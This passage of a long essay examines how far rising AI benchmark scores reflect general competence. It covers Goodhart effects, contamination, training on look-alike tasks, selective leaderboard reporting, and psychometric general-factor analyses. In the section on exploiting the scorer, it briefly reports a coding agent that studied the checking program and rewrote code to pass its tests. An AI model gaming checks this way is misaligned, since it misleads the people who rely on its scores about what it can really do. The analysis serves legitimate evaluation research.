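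### Which of the critics' claims are out of date

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also listed things that AI systems could not do in early 2026. Part of the list aged quickly.

They wrote that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar by estimating how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest such time at about 5 hours in January 2026 and about 12 hours by early March, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models had reached about a working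 week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had since added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but models clearly handle much longer tasks than they did in February.

The remark that models had solved only "isolated" open problems in mathematics became outdated in October, when OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results, by the count in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Quattrociocchi and colleagues also relied on 2023 analyses to claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system's work on real freelance projects is as good as a professional's. Freelance projects don't represent all jobs, and the model still failed at most of them, but 41.3% is more than a small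 fraction.

Their economic evidence is harder to judge. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but most of those years are still to come. There are signs that AI is affecting hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) examined 34.8 million US job postings and inferred each firm's exposure to AI agents from how its share price moved with agent use. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure predicted 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, with the decline concentrated in non-senior jobs. The study does not show how productivity has changed. Slow economic change would be weak evidence against intelligence anyway, because companies would take years to reorganise around a new technology however intelligent it was.

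The criticism that has held up best concerns judgement and robustness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's newer tasks required models to design evaluations for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' moral verdicts are unstable and that explicit reasoning makes them only a little more stable. People's moral verdicts also shift with the wording of a question, so the most useful comparison would test people and models on the same changes in wording.

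### How much a single gain should change our minds

As before, a gain multiplies the odds that general competence is growing by the chance of such a gain if competence is growing, divided by the chance if it is not. The following table uses invented figures to show how much this ratio depends on the test.

| | Public test that developers aimed at | Unseen test that nobody aimed at |
|---|---|---|
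| Chance of a gain if general competence is growing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a gain if it is not | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Odds multiplied by | 1.125 | 4 |
| Someone who was 50% confident becomes | 53% confident | 80% confident |
| Someone who was 10% confident becomes | 11% confident | 31% confident |

A developer who works hard to raise a particular score will probably succeed whether or not general competence is growing, so a gain on the public test is only weak evidence that it is. It would take about twelve such gains, even if all were independent, to equal the evidence from one gain on the unseen test. Failure on the public test is more informative. The chance of no gain is 0.1 if competence is growing and 0.2 if it is not, so a score that stays flat despite the effort halves the odds that competence is growing.

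Gary Marcus seems to find the two probabilities hard to tell apart in the case of OpenAI's October proofs. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he writes that the new system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or it could be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had not said how it trained the model, what procedure it used or how often the model failed. These details matter even if Marcus underrates the proofs, because the same results would be much stronger evidence of general competence if OpenAI had trained the model mainly on other things than if it had spent most of its effort on formal mathematics.

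### Why repeated gains do not simply multiply

If one gain on an unseen test multiplies the odds by 4, it's tempting to conclude that ten gains multiply them by 4^10, which is about a million. That would be right only if the gains were independent under each hypothesis. In general,

P(both gains) = P(first gain) × P(second gain, given the first).

Suppose general competence is not growing, but there is a 15% chance that the developer has bought a large collection of training material that happens to resemble two unseen tests. If so, both scores rise. Otherwise, each score has about a 6% chance of rising independently. The chance of a gain on each test is then 0.2, as in the table. Once one score has risen, there is a 75% chance that the developer bought the material, and the chance of a gain on the other test goes up from 0.2 to 0.76.

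Assume the chance of a gain stays at 0.8 for each test if general competence *is* growing. The second gain then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.76, or about 1.05. Together, the two gains multiply the odds by about 4.2 instead of 16.

In real models, gains on different tests could have many shared causes, such as the same new data, the same leak, the same tools, or more computation for each answer. Olympiad problems and many PhD-level exam questions also both have answers that a computer can check, and developers use such problems for reinforcement learning. Gains on both are therefore weaker evidence of general competence than Chen and colleagues' picture of steadily accumulating evidence suggests.

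General competence would also be a shared cause, and we would expect it to raise many scores together, so simultaneous gains are no argument against it. It is important to choose tests that at least some of the other possible causes can't affect. In the example, a gain on a third test, in a field that the purchased material doesn't cover, would still be worth about a factor of 4.

### Five marks of an informative gain

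Five features make a gain unlikely in a system without general competence, and so make it good evidence.

1. *The test was not a target.* Chatbots converse well partly because developers train them to. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. A developer can also aim at a test indirectly, by training on material made to resemble it, so keeping the questions secret isn't enough.

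2. *The items are new.* This rules out contamination, but a test can be new and still be a target, like this year's olympiad for a model trained on past ones. Old questions, on the other hand, may have leaked into the training data of a company that had never heard of the test.

3. *Unrelated abilities rise together.* A narrow method can cope with endless new items of one kind, as Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons did. It is much less likely to improve legal argument, spatial reasoning and the planning of experiments all at once. For AI systems, testers have to measure each ability separately. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) expects such systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising errors even where they are strong. The abilities also have to be unrelated in training. Law and chemistry are very different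 subjects, but a company that buys thousands of practice questions in both has given the two scores a common cause.

4. *Little practice was needed.* Chen and colleagues are right that the chess master who took ten years plays just as well as the one who took a single year. But we are trying to infer something about ability *outside* chess. Ten years of practice go a long way towards explaining good chess, whereas someone who plays equally well after a month probably has an ability that would help with other things. Chollet makes this kind of efficiency the definition of intelligence. One can reject his definition and still treat rapid learning as evidence.

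5. *The same inner mechanism is reused.* Suppose researchers find that one mechanism inside a model does essential work in algebra, in programming and in planning a journey, and that disabling it damages all three. The model's gains in those fields would then have a common source in the model itself, which separate routines would not provide. This kind of evidence also answers the objection that like behaviour can come from unlike processes, because it is evidence about the process. The mechanism would not have to resemble anything in a human brain. It is the hardest kind of evidence to get, and Bergen, one of the four who argued in *Nature* that models are already generally intelligent, says of their makers' success that "we do not understand why we were successful".

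## Test scores as targets: Goodhart's law and benchmark training

Once customers and investors compare models by a benchmark, developers usually make raising the score a goal in itself, and the score may go up without the models getting better at much else. Almost everyone accepts that this happens, but people disagree about how much of the rise in scores it explains.

### Why targets go wrong

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that regularities in monetary data tended to break down when policymakers tried to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures. Each involves a goal, such as finding a model that programs well, and an imperfect measure of it, such as a benchmark score.

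*Regressional* Goodhart comes from luck. A score reflects ability plus noise, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks some noise. If ability and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected lead in ability = lead in score × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise).

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points for ability and 3 for noise. A model that scores 10 points above average is then expected to be only 10 × 16/25 = 6.4 points above average in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

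*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, had this problem near the top of its scale. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that had already solved the sound problems could gain more points only by satisfying faulty tests, which is easier if it has memorised the official solutions.

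*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A history teacher can raise students' marks by drilling them in exam technique, without teaching them any history. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test by training it in the answer format.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A leaderboard also involves parties with different aims, because the organisers want to find the best model while each company wants its own model to come first.

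A score can still be useful despite these problems. In the regressional example, the higher-scoring model is probably the better one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

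With benchmarks, a score can rise without the ability in four main ways: contamination, training on look-alike tasks, selective reporting, and exploiting the scorer.

### Contamination

By mid-2024, the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of school maths problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of this was memory. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from language models, and matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. When other people tried to spot the new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder.

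Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave the old problems a high probability, a sign that these models had partly memorised them. But the leading models showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved over half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores by a few points, but most of the models' ability was real.

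*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a successor from November 2026, is more worrying. It tests four open base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

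| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4%, which can't be a fair estimate of how well it programs. But the method also misses anything a model has memorised but does not reproduce word for word. Two of the four models lost no more than 1.5 points, which may be the more useful finding because it shows that a high score does not require a leak.

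Post-training shows signs of leaks too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done by typing commands, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. Its hidden tests check the range of each voice, which the instructions never mention. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. Textbooks contain fairly standard ranges for choirs, so this example isn't conclusive. But the model mentioned apparent hidden rules while working on 14.3% of 63 tasks, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor.

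Evidence about the strongest models is mixed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to guess a hidden answer option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions, which suggests they had seen some of the old ones. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares five leading models' university-level proofs on problems with and without a solution online. A score of 0.9 counted as a pass, and the average was only 0.017 higher for problems with a solution online, which was not a significant difference. The study used an AI search tool to identify these problems, and the tool may have missed some solutions.

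The usual remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a testing platform that draws new questions from recent mathematics papers and retires its older sets. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend held-out tests under strict access controls.

### Training on look-alike tasks

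Slightly changing familiar tasks can sometimes reveal that a model was trained on similar ones, which testing it on new questions cannot do. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models still kept more than four-fifths of their original score, and some of the drop may be because the alterations made the tasks harder.

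A more direct method is to train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's and see what improves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* for Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from the arena. As that share increased, the copies' win rate against a comparison model on a separate set of arena questions rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

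The training produced a large gain on what it targeted but none on MMLU, as the targeting version of the artefact view predicts. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a short training run on conversations would add little of that. A different kind of conversation would have been a better comparison.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested three programs that automatically improve an AI agent by rewriting the instructions or code around its model, in this case GPT-5.5, without changing the model's weights. Each optimiser got 200 trial runs to improve the same agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents again before giving each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22 tasks.

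The results after the first phase were mostly reported for all 22 tasks together, but one can work out the scores on the new tasks by subtraction:

| Agent | 12 practised tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

All three optimisers raised the score on the practised tasks. GEPA's agent did worse on the new tasks than the unoptimised agent, while the other two agents did better. GEPA had expanded the agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103, much of it advice about particular tasks. Meta Harness had made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished. RELAI-VCL rejected any change that broke something the agent could already do.

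Each agent made only two attempts at each task, so GEPA's shortfall on the new tasks amounts to three attempts out of 20 and could easily be chance. GEPA's instructions are better evidence of overfitting than its score. Wang and colleagues also work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Still, the experiment illustrates why knowing that a system was optimised for a test is not enough to tell whether its gain is narrow. All three optimisers worked on the same tasks with the same budget, and two of them produced improvements that carried over to the new tasks.

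### Selective reporting

Singh and colleagues also audited the arena, using records of two million votes and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

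Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. Picking the best of several versions that really differ would raise the score more, though part of that gain would be real quality. The paper's estimates of the gain from such versions are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the arena.

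Selection can therefore determine which model ranks first, but it poorly explains why scores keep rising for years. The best of 1,000 identical copies would score only about 32 points too high, so a company would need far more hidden attempts each year to sustain even a modest rise.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden attempts it would take to undermine a given lead. On another leaderboard, they examine 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even assuming no hidden attempts. This is a good reason to ignore small differences in rank, but it has little bearing on the difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2026.

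### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, gave coding agents 12 correct but slow programs and measured how much the agents sped them up. A few of the first results were implausibly good. In one case, the agent had studied how the checking program tested its work and rewritten the code to suit those tests.

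This isn't always easy to distinguish from good engineering, because programmers do tune software for the work they expect it to do. Cui and colleagues suggest swapping in equivalent test data and checking whether the speedup persists. They discarded the shortcuts they found and reran those cases under stricter rules. The remaining speedups still averaged between 3 and 10 times, depending on the agent.

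So the shortcuts produced some very high scores but not most of the improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about this kind of long-tailed error, in which the most extreme scores are the least trustworthy.

### Are scores higher on the benchmarks developers care about?

Most of these studies look at one benchmark or one kind of task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a much broader comparison. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

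score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, and the leading models gain about 0.55 units a year.

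To check for gaming, they estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that developers "optimise for" and once from ten that they do not. If targeting explained most of the rise, models should look much more capable on the first group. The difference was only 0.12 units, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate, or a sixth at the faster rate since April 2024. It is also about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a benchmark where α is 1, it would raise a score from 50% to 53%.

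They also repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random to check whether a difference of this size could be due to chance. Depending on the set-up, between 10% and 37% of the random divisions gave a difference at least as large, with an average of 22%, so the result is quite compatible with no effect.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that scores mainly measure the effort spent raising them, but it has limits. A benchmark counted as one that developers optimise for if any of eight companies had published a score on it. However, companies may train for tests they never mention, and practice for one test can help with a similar one.

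The method also cannot measure the pressure to optimise directly. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the two groups have separate zero points. Comparing them requires a benchmark that belongs to both groups, which is impossible because one contains only targeted benchmarks and the other only untargeted ones. Ho and colleagues tried different benchmarks as the link and averaged the results, which reduces the dependence on any one choice but does not solve the problem. If training had raised every model's results on the targeted benchmarks by the same amount, those benchmarks would appear easier and the calculation would show no difference.

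A developer that had inflated its scores on benchmarks of its own choosing would be easier to notice, because its models would do better on those benchmarks than their general level predicted. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation. Claude models were better than predicted at repairing software and worse at a test involving images. On most benchmarks with plenty of data, however, a single number for each model predicted the scores fairly well.

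### What a fixed test cannot guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith have a more general objection, which would apply even to a benchmark with no leaks and no cheating. A test measures a model's average error on n items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i and yᵢ is the correct one. This is a good estimate of the error to expect on further items from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of tasks. If the mixture changes, a small R̂ guarantees nothing.

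Suppose a model gets 5% of test items wrong, and 40% of a real job is a kind of task that was not on the test. Its error rate on the job is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × (error rate on the new kind of task), which could be anything from 3% to 43%.

They think that in human life the mixture always changes, because people and their surroundings are *non-ergodic*, meaning that what happens along one history need not match the average over all possible histories. In an example from economics, a bet multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. They conclude that no sample of past behaviour can be adequate, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

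The formal point is correct, and it limits what any one benchmark can show. But it does not support the conclusion, because evidence can be strong without being a guarantee. Passing a driving test in Norway does not guarantee that someone can drive in Cairo, but a person who has driven safely in ten very different countries will probably manage in an eleventh. Similarly, a model that does well on a new benchmark with unfamiliar tasks has coped with a change of distribution. Many such successes are good evidence that it can cope with other changes, provided that the successes do not share a cause such as the same training material.

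Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. No theorem guarantees this either. We believe it because we have seen people handle many new situations.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed benchmark does not show that a capability is absent. But they also predict that constantly renewed tests will show that models cannot cope with sequences missing from their training data. Taken literally, that prediction was already false in 2024, when even the most overfitted models solved some of the new problems that Zhang and colleagues had commissioned. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these were new examples of a familiar kind. Their prediction would then be about new *kinds* of task, and school maths problems cannot test it.

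## General ability and rising scores, in models and in people

Ho and colleagues could predict most benchmark scores fairly well from one number per model, though they say a single number can't really capture what a model can do. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people in 1904 and still disagree about what the number represents. IQ scores also rose for decades, and psychologists don't agree that people became more intelligent.

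### How one number can summarise many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in step). Across a wide range of ability tests, the correlations in people average about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying ability, general intelligence, or *g*.

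To find the dimension that best accounts for the pattern, a statistician first rescales the tests so that scores on each vary by the same amount. The next step is to look for the weighted sum of the scores that differs most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and the usual measure of its importance is its share of all the variation in the scores. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, then

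share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

In principal component analysis, the first component accounts for 55% of the variation in scores when ten tests all correlate at 0.5, and 10% when the tests are unrelated. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%. Factor analysis is a closely related method which, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one. Both methods give a general factor, the single statistical dimension that best accounts for the tendency of scores to rise and fall together.

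Separate batteries of tests, meant to measure different abilities, have produced human general factors that correlated above 0.95 with each other, so the factor is not specific to one set of tests. It also predicts school results, job performance and health. Psychologists have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and mice.

### Thomson's rival explanation

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then have about 25 skills in common. If a person's score is just the number of relevant skills they have, the correlation between two tests is

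skills in common / skills per test = 25 / 50 = 0.5.

This roughly matches what psychologists observe, and a factor analysis of the scores would produce a strong general factor. Mutualism, another rival account, holds that separate abilities help one another grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern in test scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Thomson accepted that the pattern exists but denied that a single capacity causes it.

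Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* presents a similar choice between explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

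On Thomson's account, some people are still more broadly competent than others, but this breadth has no single source. Someone with 80 of the 100 skills will beat someone with 40 on nearly every test. The source of the breadth would matter under Krakauer and colleagues' definition of intelligence, but not under Legg and Hutter's.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023) carried out the best-known search for a general factor in language models, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and general knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for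 66% of the variation in scores. They put the figure for people at 40% to 50%.

Other collections of models give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

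A stronger factor does not mean that models are more generally intelligent than people. Random error weakens correlations, and models can reduce it by answering thousands of questions without getting tired or distracted. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also narrower than a full IQ test, since none involved spatial puzzles. Narrowness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts of the widely used Wechsler IQ tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

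Ilić and Gignac call their finding "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill already acquired. An intelligence test should present something new, and it is hard to know what is new to a system trained on much of the internet. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He proposed a new set of IQ tests, written by experts, for which programmers could not supply data or methods afterwards. Ilić and Gignac think modern models may partly meet this standard, but that these models still often fail to generalise what they have learned.

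The general factor may also partly reflect the size of the models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of weights. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. Still, 0.48 is about the average correlation for people, so much shared variation remains. If larger models do better because they learn more general methods, controlling for size also removes some of the general ability that the researchers were looking for.

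The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) where Ilić found one. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from Ai2, a research institute that builds open models, shows why this can happen. Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without telling the program what each benchmark was for. The analysis found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. But ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests, and a study without them could hardly have found a safety dimension. Ai2 says that other benchmarks might produce other dimensions, and all the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier.

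Ai2 also found that a benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually count it as a safety benchmark. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and a model that confuses the two may give the prejudiced answer by mistake.

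Epoch AI found a small second dimension, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it, nearly all from Anthropic, were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The dimension was only borderline significant, but it fit what Anthropic was known to be working on. Epoch AI therefore took it as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which each ability needs its own work.

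### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer asked how the general factor in language models, which he calls G, has changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of late 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because early models never took the newer tests and developers stopped reporting the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

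Much of that could be due to time. If you test children aged 5 to 15 together, those with bigger feet will have larger vocabularies, because older children have more of both. Likewise, Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes up every correlation. Krakauer therefore used each model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, and analysed how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77%. He also compared the results with randomly shuffled scores. The first factor was much stronger than chance would produce, while no second factor passed this check.

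He names two confounds that this correction doesn't remove. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies optimise for benchmarks they know about. If a company optimised harder than its rivals for all five tests, its models would score above the trend on all five, and this would look like general ability.

The "fall" in his title comes from dividing the models into periods. On four benchmarks (the core set without GPQA Diamond), he found the following:

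| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's view, G was strongest while every company used the same method, training larger models on more text. It then weakened as companies specialised, especially once reasoning models such as o1 arrived. With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each.

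The figure for the last period provides almost no evidence because it comes from only four models. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variation on average. Krakauer says he could not test this period statistically and calls its apparent second factor descriptive.

The earlier fall is based on more data, but it may simply reflect models becoming more alike in overall ability. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to the benchmark, which has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 among the models, the correlation between benchmarks is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the first of four components has a share of 92.5%. If the variance of general ability is only 1 among later models, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 62.5%. General ability is just as real in the later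 models and could be much higher on average. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, which left some models less room to differ.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability against another once the general factor is set aside. When he removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing that component nearly guarantees a negative average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school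 maths with programming (0.53), which suggests some real specialisation.

A real fall in G would not mean that ability had fallen, because G describes how similarly the tests rank the models. If every model gained ten points on every test, the correlations would not change. On Krakauer's scale, which runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o scores 86 and o1-preview scores 100. He considers this rise largely uninformative, because developers build each model to be better than the last. Finding out whether general ability grew requires comparing earlier and later test-takers directly, as psychologists have long done with people.

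### The Flynn effect

In the 1980s James Flynn documented that average IQ scores had been rising from one generation to the next. The rise, now called the Flynn effect, has been about 3 points a decade in the United States for roughly a century, according to *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, and 7 or 8 points a decade in some other countries. It is easy to miss because test publishers periodically reset the average score to 100. Researchers detect it by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, or the same test to successive generations.

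A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 points, or two standard deviations, in a century. By today's norms, the average American of a hundred years ago would score about 70, near the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half of all Americans in the 1920s were intellectually disabled, so scores must have risen more than intelligence in the ordinary sense did.

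The gains are still real in some sense, and they are far too fast for genetic change alone to explain. Researchers most often cite better schooling, medical care and nutrition around birth, all of which could make people more able. Others suspect that people now approach the tests differently. Someone used to sorting things by abstract rules, for example, will find many test items easier than an equally clever person who is not. A third possibility is that better conditions let people specialise, developing some abilities more than others.

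### Whether a test still measures the same thing

Some of these explanations make different predictions, which psychologists can check. They start from a simple model of the score on each part of an IQ test:

score = b + λ × g + a part peculiar to the subtest.

Here b is the expected subtest score of someone whose general ability, g, equals the earlier generation's average, which is set to zero. The loading λ measures how strongly the subtest score depends on g. A test has *measurement invariance* across two generations if b and λ are the same for both, so that people of equal ability have equal expected scores in either generation. Average scores can then rise only if average g rises, and each subtest's average rises in proportion to its loading.

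If g rises by 10 points, the averages on two subtests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 should rise by 8 and 4 points. If they rise by 3 and 9 points instead, no rise in g can account for both, and something has made the second subtest easier for the later generation.

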